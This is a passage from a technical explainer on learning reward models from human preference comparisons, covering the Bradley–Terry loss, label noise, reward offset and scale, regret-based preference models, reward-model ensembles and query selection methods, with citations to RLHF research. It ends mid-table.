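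$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^i\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^i\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^j\right)}$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$, $H$ is the length of the fragment, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better fragment, meaning the one with the higher total reward. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability that it picks the better fragment approaches 1. At $\beta = 1$, it picks the better fragment 73% of the time if the totals differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3.

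Setting the factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes a teacher short-sighted by giving early steps in a fragment less weight than late ones. This imitates a person who mainly remembers how the fragment ended. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 50-step fragment, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

Two more teachers use a threshold that rises as the agent improves. It is 10% of the current policy's average reward over a fragment of the same length. If the policy averages 500 points in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 25 points per 50-step fragment, so the threshold is 2.5 points.

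Lee and colleagues tested these teachers on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. They used two learning algorithms: an updated version of the 2017 method, and PEBBLE, which explores before collecting any labels and reuses old experience.

| Teacher | How it answers | Effect on the trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the higher total | Fairly good results, used as the reference |
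| Stochastic | Follows the formula with $\beta = 1$ | Often poor |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | Often poor |
| Skipping | Drops the pair if both totals are below the threshold | Better than the oracle on hard tasks such as Quadruped |
| Tie-giving | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than the threshold | Better than the oracle on hard tasks such as Quadruped |
| Short-sighted | Counts late steps more, with $\gamma = 0.9$ | No conclusion drawn |

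A teacher who never errs isn't always the best one. The oracle has to name a winner even when two clips are practically identical, and the reward model then learns a trivial difference as if it were a real preference. A teacher who can call a tie or pass avoids this, so the "tie" and "can't tell" keys are useful for training as well as for the labeller's comfort.

The poor results with wrong answers are harder to reconcile with the Atari experiments, where similar error rates did little harm. The tasks, learning algorithms and number of labels all differed, and any of these could be responsible. Agents had at most 2,000 labels on the walking tasks, against 6,800 in the Atari runs, so each wrong label had fewer correct ones to outweigh it. Lee and colleagues made only marginal gains by allowing for errors when fitting the reward model, as the 2017 method did. Adikari and colleagues flipped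 up to 15% of the labels in their Cheetah experiments and still got reasonable performance. So there doesn't seem to be a single error rate at which the method fails.

Real labelling teams mix all of these faults. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) generated 100 scripted labellers for each task, each with its own degree of randomness, short-sightedness, carelessness and readiness to call a tie. The chance of a wrong answer ranged from zero to 20%, and a randomly chosen labeller judged each pair. The researchers limited how far the labels could shift the reward model's internal representation, and gave more weight to more confident ensemble members. With these changes, PEBBLE recovered the performance it had lost to the inconsistent labels.

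However, all 100 labellers based their answers on the same true reward, so none would have rewarded the Pong agent for hitting the ball instead of scoring.

### Labellers who disagree about the goal

The scripted labellers in *LEMUR* have different preferences. As a baseline, Adikari and colleagues fitted a single reward model to both labellers' pooled answers, which is what happens by default when several contractors work on the same run. Agents trained this way made almost no progress on any of the four tasks, whereas training with a separate reward model for each labeller worked well. The scoring somewhat favoured the separate models, because that method trained six policies and credited each labeller with the best of them, while the pooled method trained only one. But this advantage can't explain why the pooled agents barely learned.

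Adikari and colleagues also ran a small test with human labellers. Two of the researchers acted as the conflicting labellers for the Cheetah robot, one preferring fast movement and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each compared 200 pairs of 50-step clips over eight sessions, in under half an hour in total. An agent trained only on the first person's answers took long, bounding strides. One trained only on the second person's answers moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. Training on both sets of answers, with separate reward models, produced a policy that balanced the two preferences.

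A few hundred human comparisons are enough to give the same robot two visibly different gaits. But both labellers had helped develop the method and had a written goal. The 2018 contractors also had a goal, and they drifted from it once they started trying to help. That kind of behaviour is what a test with two developers as labellers is least likely to reveal.

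## Fitting the reward model to the comparisons

A comparison records which of two fragments a person preferred, but the agent needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues linked comparisons to rewards with a formula that turns predicted rewards into the probability of each answer. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the answers people gave.

The reward model is a small network. For the simulated robots, it had two hidden layers of 64 units. For Atari, it took four stacked screen images of 84 by 84 pixels, passed them through four convolutional layers and a layer of 64 units, and produced one number. Ibarz and colleagues kept the Atari network but left the agent's action out of the input because including it hadn't helped.

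### From predicted rewards to a probability

The reward model predicts a reward for each step, and the total for fragment $i$ is

$$\hat R_i = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^i, a_t^i)$$

The probability that a person prefers fragment 1 to fragment 2 is then

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{\hat R_1}$ gives the second, which is the logistic function of the difference between the totals. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess are similar, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* follow the same rule, except that they sum true rewards.

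Suppose the model predicts totals of 3 and 1 for two fragments. The difference is 2, so the probability that the person prefers the first fragment is $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.881$. Totals of 103 and 101 would give the same probability. Each total is a sum with no discount factor, so a good event counts equally wherever it falls in the fragment.

### The loss, and allowing for slips

The label puts weights $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$ on the two fragments: 1 and 0 for a clear preference, or one half each for a tie. The reward model minimises the cross-entropy between the labels and its predictions:

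$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu(1) \ln \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \ln \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \right)$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons in the dataset. With totals of 3 and 1, a label in favour of the first fragment adds $-\ln 0.881 = 0.127$ to the loss, and a label in favour of the second adds $-\ln 0.119 = 2.127$. A tie adds the average of these, 1.127. The least a tie can add is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, when the totals are equal.

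The plain formula implies that people almost never make mistakes on obvious pairs. In fact anyone can press the wrong key, however different the clips are. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the probability to

$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

In the example, 0.881 becomes 0.843. Half of random answers are correct by chance, so the assumption amounts to 5% wrong labels, the low end of the range of error rates that Ibarz and colleagues later found among their contractors.

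The table shows what happens when a label contradicts the model's prediction. The "push" is the slope of the loss, or how strongly the label shifts the predicted totals towards agreement with it.

| Predicted difference | Cost, plain formula | Cost, 10% random answers | Push, plain formula | Push, 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
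| 10 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

Under the plain formula, one mistaken label at a difference of 10 adds as much loss as about 80 correct labels on the pair with totals of 3 and 1. Its gradient also stays near its maximum, so training distorts the rewards of ordinary steps to reduce that one loss. With the random-answer term, the loss can't exceed 3.0 and the gradient almost disappears.

This protection also weakens valid corrections: if the model is confidently wrong and the person is right, the correction has as little effect as a slip would. A reward model with this term therefore needs another safeguard against becoming too confident on little evidence. The imitation library leaves the term out by default, so anyone who uses the library with hand-labelled comparisons should probably switch it on.

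### How a label on a fragment becomes a reward for each step

The formula uses only the fragments' total rewards, so a label pushes the reward for every step of the winning fragment up, and for every step of the losing fragment down, by the same amount. If the totals are 3 and 1 and the label favours the first fragment, the push under the plain formula is $1 - 0.881 = 0.119$ per step.

The reward model can learn which steps matter only from many comparisons. The same network scores every step, so steps that look alike get similar rewards, whichever fragment they come from. In Pong, images of the ball crossing the middle of the court appear about equally often in preferred and rejected fragments, so the updates to their predicted reward roughly cancel. Images of the ball passing the opponent's paddle appear mostly in preferred fragments, so their predicted reward rises.

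This works less well for events that always occur close together, because no comparison shows one without the other. The model may then place the reward a little too early or too late. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned rewards matched the true ones less closely over short intervals, and that in some games the agent could exploit the imprecise timing.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

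Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises both fragments' totals by $cL$, where $L$ is the length of each fragment, so the difference between them stays the same. The comparisons therefore don't determine the reward's offset, meaning where its zero lies.

If every episode has the same length, the offset doesn't matter, because it adds the same amount to every possible return. It matters a great deal when the agent's behaviour determines when the episode ends. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of a grid in which each step towards a goal costs 1 point. A route of five steps returns −5 and a route of ten returns −10, so the agent does best by taking the shortest route. Adding 2 to every step changes the returns to +5 and +10, and the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. Both rewards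 predict the same answers to every comparison. In grid worlds whose episodes could end early, the researchers found that reward models of this kind performed catastrophically without some way of handling the offset.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by preventing episodes from ending early, though they did so for another reason. Another remedy is to let fragments run past the end of an episode and fix the reward for each extra step at zero. If a three-step fragment reaches the goal after one step, adding 2 to the reward for every step before the end of an episode raises its total by only 2. The same change raises the total of a three-step fragment that hasn't reached the goal by 6, so the constant no longer cancels. The imitation library's RandomFragmenter never produces fragments that extend past the end of an episode, so users who train on episodes of variable length have to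 deal with the offset themselves.

In theory, the labeller's mistakes determine the scale of the reward. Doubling the fragments' totals from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2 raises the predicted probability that people choose the first from 0.881 to 0.982, which fits worse if they choose it only 88% of the time. But if the labels are perfectly consistent, as a synthetic labeller's usually are, a larger scale always fits better. The scale then depends on when training stops and how heavily it penalises large values.

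For these reasons Christiano and colleagues normalized the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues did the same every 100,000 steps, calculating the mean and standard deviation from the labelled clips. They chose 0.05 by experiment because the policy's training is very sensitive to the scale of the reward.

### Ten against eleven, ten against a hundred

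Comparisons also give little information about how much better one event is than another. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a clip worth 10 points loses to a clip worth 11 and to a clip worth 100, and the label is the same both times. The model can learn the difference only from clips that fall in between. For example, a clip with five 10-point events beats the clip worth 11 and loses to the clip worth 100, but the labeller may never see one.

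This may have hurt the agent in Seaquest, where the player shoots enemies and rescues divers. The comparisons didn't show how much more a full rescue is worth than shooting. The agent scored about 500, while the same learning algorithm scored 12,400 when trained on the true score. The agent also never learned to surface for air, which the researchers blame on removing the boundaries between episodes, so the gap has at least two causes.

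The size of the difference between outcomes matters most when the agent has to take risks. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. If the prize is 11, the agent should gamble, and if it is 9, it shouldn't. An error-free labeller who compares outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so no number of these labels is enough to determine whether the agent should gamble.

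### Guarding against overfitting

A few thousand comparisons are so little data that a neural network that processes images could easily memorise them. On Atari, the 2017 reward model was trained in repeated passes over only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels carried enough weight.

Christiano and colleagues held out $1/e$ of the data, about 37%, as a validation set. With 3,000 labels, this leaves about 1,900 for training and 1,100 for validation. The fraction probably comes from the resampling they used for the ensemble, which leaves out about that share of the data.

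The validation set controls the strength of an L2 penalty, which grows with the squares of the network's weights and discourages the network from fitting every detail of the training data. If the validation loss exceeds 1.5 times the training loss, the model is memorising and the penalty goes up. If it is below 1.1 times the training loss, the penalty is probably too strong and goes down. In the 2018 version, the penalty changed by 0.1% per learning step, so it could double in about 700 of the 6,250 steps in each round of training.

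The other guards work by making memorisation harder:

- The 2017 team used dropout on Atari and on some of the robot tasks.
- Ibarz and colleagues added random noise to the images, with an amplitude of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.
- They also charged the model for the square of each predicted reward, which discourages extreme predictions and pulls the average towards zero.

The adjustable penalty is optional in the imitation library, and two details of the code make overfitting look milder than it is. First, the code adds up the loss over all batches in each set instead of averaging it, so the ratio of validation to training loss depends on the sizes of the sets. With 37% held out, the validation loss per comparison would have to be about 2.6 times the training loss before the ratio reached 1.5. Second, the code draws a new validation set on every pass through the loop, which will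 contain comparisons that the model has already trained on.

Little published evidence shows how much each guard contributes. In one of their ablations, Christiano and colleagues removed the L2 penalty and kept only dropout. They plot the results but don't discuss them, except to remark generally that early experiments had found these modifications helpful.

The loss functions may explain why the robots learned so much better from comparisons than from exact clip totals. Learning from totals used the squared error, so missing a total of 1,000 by 10% adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as missing a total of 10 by 10%, and a few large totals can dominate training. With comparisons, the gradient of the loss with respect to a clip's predicted total never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Exact totals contain information about size that comparisons lack, but the network evidently couldn't make good use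 of it on these tasks.

### Checking the fit

One way Ibarz and colleagues checked their reward models was to compare the training loss with the lowest value it could reach. Each tie adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so if 80% of the labels are ties, the average loss can't fall below 0.555.

| Games | Loss compared with the floor |
|---|---|
| Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Fairly close |
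| Hero, Q*bert, Seaquest | 50% to 100% above |
| Enduro | More than four times as high |

By this measure Enduro had the worst reward model, yet its agents played very well. Points in Enduro build up continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point, and the synthetic labeller still prefers the higher-scoring one. The model did not fit these differences but learned the important events, such as crashes. Part of the gap may also come from the random-answer term, which adds 0.051 to the loss for even a perfectly predicted preference. That is large compared with the floor when ties are rare.

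A loss close to the floor can be just as misleading when many labels are ties. If 90% of them are ties, the floor is 0.624, and a useless model that gives every step the same reward has a loss of 0.693, only 11% higher. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye have a high proportion of ties, so their good results on this check are weak evidence that their reward models are useful.

In a second, more direct check, the researchers froze a trained policy and its reward model, let the agent play, and plotted the learned reward against the true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. Because the learned reward's offset and scale are arbitrary, a perfect model would put every point on a straight line, whatever its slope.

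With synthetic labels, the reward model generally matched the score well, and more closely over 1,000 steps than over 25. In Q*bert, the model trained on human labels didn't distinguish between covering one tile and covering two over 25 steps, but it followed the score well over 1,000. Hero showed a similar pattern. The match over longer stretches matters more for an agent that maximises its return over hundreds of steps. With human labels, the reward model didn't match the score in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, where the labellers had been pursuing goals of their own.

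These plots show the method at its best, because the researchers chose the most successful synthetic run for each game. They also cover only situations that the trained policy reaches. And the check needs a true reward, which is missing in the tasks the method is meant for.

### Do people judge by summed reward?

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people judge a fragment by the rewards inside it. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, which matches this assumption. But people may also care about where a clip begins and ends. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because it stops before the crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

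The researchers proposed that people judge by regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that an optimal policy would collect from state $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a fragment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left( \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \right)$$

The probability that a person prefers the first fragment is the logistic function of the second fragment's regret minus the first's. In the grid where each step has a reward of −1, a state five steps from the goal has a $V^*$ of −5. From there, two steps towards the goal give a total reward of −2 and lead to a state with a $V^*$ of −3, so the regret is 0. Two steps away from the goal also give −2 but lead to a state with a $V^*$ of −7, so the regret is 4. The summed-reward model predicts that people choose each fragment half the time,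 while the regret model predicts that they choose the first 98% of the time.

To test this on people, the researchers recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a grid, including what every square was worth. After excluding people who hadn't understood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. The regret model fit people's preferences better than summed reward did, but neither predicted individual answers well.

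Reward models fitted with the regret formula also led to near-optimal behaviour more often when there were few labels. With more labels, both formulas led to near-optimal behaviour. The drawback is that regret depends on the best possible behaviour under a reward that is still being learned, so the value $V^*$ changes with every update. The researchers had to approximate it even on a grid.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation for why the summed-reward formula works even if people judge by regret. Fitting the formula to regret-based answers produces an estimate of the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and all others are negative. An agent that maximises this advantage as if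 it were a reward still learns the right behaviour. It also learns faster, because each mistake lowers its reward immediately.

This might help explain why human labels beat the true score in Enduro. It can't explain why 1,400 synthetic labels slightly beat the true reward on the robots, because a program produced those labels by adding up rewards.

The explanation breaks down when the estimate is inaccurate. If the agent can collect a positive total by going round a loop, it will do so forever instead of finishing the episode. If every loop has a negative total, it will end the episode as soon as it can, even when it should carry on. A set of 1,080 small experiments compared agents that treated the estimate as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest estimate. The two differed in 75 cases, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding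 zero-reward steps after an episode ended reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Another approach is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained some subjects to add up rewards and others to calculate regret. Both groups moved towards the rule they had learned. When the researchers trained new groups the same way but tested them on an unfamiliar game, only the summed-reward training still had a significant effect. Even so, regret fitted untrained subjects' answers more closely than summed reward fitted the answers of subjects trained to use it.

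Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward, while asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect in the same game. Each group had only nine or ten people. Still, the wording used in 2017, "select the one in which better things happen", is close to the first question, so it probably suited a reward model that adds up rewards.

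Regret also has a weakness, because it assumes that the agent will behave perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one. The paper replaces the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy the labeller believes the agent will follow. In its human study, changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In a loop that starts with an untrained agent, people may therefore judge the same clip differently once they have seen the agent improve.

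Knox co-wrote all four papers, so much of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators. The tests that compared regret with summed reward used simple grid games whose rewards the subjects had learned in advance. None used one-second videos of a robot, where a person would find it much harder to work out the best possible behaviour.

Recent work has not settled on one model. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats summed reward and regret as the two mainstream options, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to training chatbots. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a labeller may not know what optimal behaviour looks like. In their model, people add up the rewards in the clip, plus a rough guess of how well the current policy will do from there. This seems easier for a person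 to judge, but unlike regret it doesn't subtract the value of the starting position. A clip therefore gets credit for beginning in a promising situation, which is the mistake Christiano and colleagues warned their Atari contractors against.

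## Ensembles of reward models and the choice of which pairs to ask about

A single reward model predicts a reward for every step but doesn't show how reliable that prediction is. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three reward models on the same set of comparisons. If all three predict similar rewards for a behaviour, the comparisons have probably covered it. It may be worth asking about another pair if the predictions differ, because the labels so far fit several different rewards.

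### Building the ensemble

With $N$ comparisons in the dataset, the procedure is:

1. For each of the three models, draw $N$ comparisons at random, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. Train each model on its own draw.
3. Rescale each model's predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation.
4. Average the three rescaled predictions at every step. The policy trains on this average.

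Because each comparison goes back into the pool, some appear in a draw several times and others not at all. A draw misses a given comparison with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 37% when $N$ is large, so each model trains on about 63% of the dataset. All three models train on about a quarter of the comparisons, and about 5% are not used by any of them.

The rescaling matters because comparisons give little information about the scale of a reward. Suppose two models give a step +1, and a third, whose rewards happen to be ten times as large, gives it −10. The plain average is −2.7, which is negative only because the third model uses a larger scale. After rescaling, the three predictions are +1, +1 and −1, and the average is +0.33.

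Averaging makes the reward steadier. If the models' errors were independent, averaging three models would reduce the typical error of a single model by 42%. But the models share many of their labels, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the reduction is only 18%.

The spread between the models can also guide the choice of pairs to show the labeller, as it did in the 2017 algorithm. It can enter the policy's reward too, either as a bonus that attracts the agent to uncertain behaviour or as a penalty that discourages it.

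### Disagreement sampling

The imitation library implements the 2017 selection rule in a class called ActiveSelectionFragmenter, which works on top of the random fragmenter. To choose 50 pairs with an oversampling factor of 10, the value used in 2017, it does the following:

1. Draw 500 pairs of fragments at random.
2. Have every model in the ensemble predict the total reward of both fragments in each pair.
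3. Give each pair a score for how much the models disagree about it.
4. Sort the pairs by score and send the top 50 to the labeller.

Scoring the candidate pairs takes little computation. With 25-step fragments, ten candidate pairs and three models, choosing one question takes 1,500 reward predictions, or about 8 million for an Atari run with 5,500 questions. By comparison, computing rewards for 50 million steps of play with three models takes 150 million predictions. Most of the extra computation comes from training and running three networks instead of one.

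Step 4 ranks each pair separately, so if the models disagree about one moment in a game, many of the top 50 pairs may show that moment, and the labeller answers nearly the same question repeatedly. The library makes this more likely, because when its training loop supplies only the guaranteed minimum number of steps, each step appears in about ten candidate fragments on average.

### Three scores for disagreement

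The library offers three scores for step 3. Let $d_m$ be model $m$'s predicted total reward for the first fragment minus its predicted total for the second, and let $p_m$ be the resulting probability that a person prefers the first. In an ensemble of three models, the differences on pair A might be +1, −1 and +0.5, so the models disagree about which fragment is better. On pair B they might be +4, +8 and +12, so all three models give a high probability that a person prefers the first fragment.

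| Score | Definition | Pair A | Pair B | Pair chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return difference ("logit") | Variance of $d_m$ | 1.08 | 16 | B |
| Probability | Variance of $p_m$ | 0.039 | 0.00007 | A |
| Label | $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of models that favour the first fragment | 0.22 | 0 | A |

The return-difference score picks the pair whose answer all three models already predict. If the labeller gives that answer, it barely changes any model, because each had given it a probability of at least 98%. The models disagree about how much better the first fragment is, but a label can't settle that. Three models that differed only in the scale of their rewards could also produce differences of +4, +8 and +12.

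The probability score avoids this because the logistic function flattens large differences. The label score avoids it too, but with three models it can only be 0 or 0.22. All the pairs that split the ensemble therefore tie, and the sorting routine orders them arbitrarily.

The library uses the return-difference score by default, but Christiano and colleagues describe taking the variance of the models' predictions about which fragment will win. Their method is closer to the other two scores. Reproducing it with the library requires changing this setting to "probability".

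### Does it beat choosing at random?

Christiano and colleagues tested two variants of their algorithm with synthetic labels. One kept the ensemble but chose pairs at random, which shows the effect of selection. The other also chose pairs at random but used a single reward model, so comparing the two variants shows the effect of averaging. The researchers present the results as learning curves, and their only conclusion about selection is that disagreement sampling made performance worse in some tasks. They call disagreement sampling a crude approximation to what they wanted.

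A year later Ibarz and colleagues dropped ensemble-based selection. In their Atari experiments, it did no better than random choice and slowed updates to the reward model. They give no figures for this comparison.

The most favourable early evidence comes from a walking task. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, compared random choice with disagreement sampling and with entropy sampling, which looks for pairs that the reward model considers closest to a toss-up. Entropy sampling needs only one model. It computes

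$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

for each candidate pair and keeps those with the highest values. $H$ is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0 as the prediction becomes certain. On Quadruped, a four-legged robot, both methods beat random choice. On the simpler Walker and Cheetah robots, neither brought any extra gain.

In their *B-Pref* benchmark, Lee and colleagues returned to Quadruped and ran six selection rules ten times each. The additional rules selected for coverage, meaning pairs that differ from one another as much as possible, either alone or after first narrowing the candidates by disagreement or entropy. Coverage should reduce repeated questions, but on its own it did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. Disagreement and entropy sampling did best.

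In the same experiment, a labeller who could declare ties did so more often on the uncertain pairs. The reward model therefore received fewer clear preferences, yet the agents earned higher returns. Lee and colleagues think the returns were higher because the uncertain pairs carried more information. A tie can be informative if some of the models had predicted a clear winner.

These two positive results overlap a good deal, because the same group produced both and the *B-Pref* comparison used only the robot on which selection had already helped. Adikari and colleagues provide some independent support, since they got a consistent gain on the Cheetah robot by favouring uncertain pairs.

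More recent evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports that active selection does not easily outperform random choice at equal labelling budgets in online DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. The selection rule first finds cases in which the policy is uncertain, then filters them by the gap between predicted rewards.

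All of the robot results above also used programs that label instantly and, in most cases, without error. People may find the uncertain pairs harder to label, because two fragments that the reward model can't separate are often close in quality, and people make more mistakes on close pairs. Selecting uncertain pairs could therefore increase the share of wrong labels, an effect that doesn't appear when the labeller is a perfect program.

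### Uncertainty and the value of an answer

Disagreement within the ensemble measures how unsure the reward model is, but a comparison is useful only if the answer would improve the agent. Suppose the models disagree about whether a fallen robot is better off on its back or on its side. If the policy has already learned to stay upright, the answer won't change its behavior.

The quantity that Christiano and colleagues would have liked to use is the expected value of information. For a question $Q$ with possible answers $y$, it is

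$$\text{EVOI}(Q) = \sum_y P(y \mid Q)\, V_y - V_{\text{now}}$$

Here $V_{\text{now}}$ is the return expected from the current policy and $V_y$ is the return expected after retraining on answer $y$. Akrour's group approximated this value in 2012 for problems with simple linear rewards. Lee and colleagues explain in *PEBBLE* that the exact calculation is intractable because it averages over every trajectory the updated policy might produce. Even a rough version would take a lot of computation. Choosing among ten candidate pairs with two possible answers each would mean retraining the reward model and the policy 20 times.

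Information gain is a compromise. It measures how much an answer is expected to reveal about the reward model, without asking what the policy would do with it. With $M$ models in the ensemble, an estimate is

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the ensemble's average prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual models. Subtracting the second term removes the part of the uncertainty that comes from the two fragments being closely matched, which no change in the reward model would eliminate.

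For pair A the gain is 0.995 − 0.879, or about 0.12 bits. For pair B it is about 0.009 bits. Suppose every model gives each fragment in a third pair a 50% chance of being preferred. The entropy of this pair is 1 bit, the maximum, so entropy sampling would choose it first. But its information gain is 1 − 1 = 0, because the models all make the same prediction and no answer can be evidence for one model over another.

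The estimate is better with many models, and training dozens of networks is expensive. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe a cheaper source of models called PreferenceEKF. It works as follows:

1. Train one reward model briefly on a small set of comparisons and record how its weights change.
2. Find the few directions in which the weights moved most.
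3. Represent the uncertainty about the reward model as a bell-shaped distribution over positions along those directions.
4. After each answer, update the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for revising an estimate as measurements arrive.
5. Draw as many reward models as needed from the distribution and use them to calculate the information gain of the next candidate pairs.

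An ordinary ensemble retrains every member on all comparisons so far, while this method processes only the newest comparison. On two sets of robot-control benchmarks, it predicted preferences at least as well as four other ways of estimating uncertainty and ran much faster.

The agents trained on its reward models were competitive with those trained on the alternatives, a weaker result than the one for predicting preferences. The questions in the experiments also came from a fixed pool of trajectories, so the results don't show how well the method works when the policy keeps changing and producing new behaviour.

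### Questions about behaviour the policy has left behind

In a loop that stores old experience, a program can easily choose pairs that no longer matter. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) propose in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why clever selection rules often do little better than random choice.

In their demonstration, a point moves around a 10-by-10 square, by up to 1 unit in each direction per step, and has to reach a goal quickly. They trained it with PEBBLE, which draws its questions from a store of past experience, and plotted the fragments that each selection rule chose. Both random choice and disagreement sampling mostly picked fragments from places that the current policy no longer visited. The answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to improve it in the places the policy was visiting.

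Disagreement sampling can make this worse. A reward model usually has the most labels for behaviour that the policy has been producing for a while, and the fewest for odd behaviour from early in training. If the program searches the whole store for uncertainty, it will often select the odd behaviour.

The remedy is to ask only about the most recent trajectories. Code that already stores candidates can do this with a smaller store, so that old trajectories drop out sooner. This change improved learning considerably in the navigation task.

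Hu and colleagues also tested on walking robots whether some questions about older behaviour might still be useful, for example to find rewarding situations that the policy had abandoned. They took 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store of trajectories and the rest from recent ones, and performance fell in both cases. This is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the overall results of their method, because the method also changes how the policy reuses its experience.

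The diagnosis fits PEBBLE better than it fits the Atari results. Hu and colleagues cite the experience of Ibarz and colleagues as part of the puzzle, but the Atari system already took each round's pairs from the policy's latest trajectories, so old behaviour can't explain why disagreement sampling failed there. Uncertainty estimates from a small ensemble may have been too poor, or random pairs from recent play may already have been informative enough.

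For someone building the loop, restricting questions to recent behaviour is fairly clearly a higher priority than training an ensemble. The restriction takes almost no extra effort and has direct experimental support. An ensemble takes several times as much compute to train as a single reward model, and how much it helps in choosing pairs varies from task to task.

### Rewarding the agent for uncertain behaviour

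A selection rule can only choose among things the agent has already done. To make the agent produce more informative behaviour, a designer can add the ensemble's spread to the reward:

$$r_t = \bar r(o_t, a_t) + \lambda\, \sigma(o_t, a_t)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the models' predictions, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\lambda$ sets the size and direction of the adjustment. With a positive $\lambda$, the agent seeks out steps where the models disagree. The labeller then sees this behaviour, and both the disagreement and the bonus shrink. The imitation library includes a wrapper that adds the standard deviation to the policy's reward, while the reward model still trains only on the comparisons.

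RUNE, a method that Liang and colleagues published in 2022, uses such a bonus. A more elaborate version is the work of Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*. Their agent learns three things besides its policy: the reward, the way the environment responds to its actions, and a value function, which estimates the return still to come. It keeps an ensemble for each. Before every move, it imagines 512 possible sequences of actions, usually seven steps long, improves the best ones over six rounds, and carries out the first action of the winner. It scores a sequence by

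$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\left(\bar r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\right) + \gamma^H\left(\bar q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead and $\bar q_H$ is the estimated return after that. The three $\sigma$ terms are the uncertainties about the reward, the environment and the value. When the agent has used up its comparisons, it stops planning and follows its learned policy.

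Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-world tasks with budgets of 500 to 10,000 synthetic comparisons. Its success rate, averaged over all of training, was 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net, neither of which uses planning. Because this average includes early training, agents that learn quickly score higher, and it shouldn't be read as a final success rate.

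The researchers also switched off the uncertainty terms and their rule for choosing pairs:

| Switched off | Average success |
|---|---|
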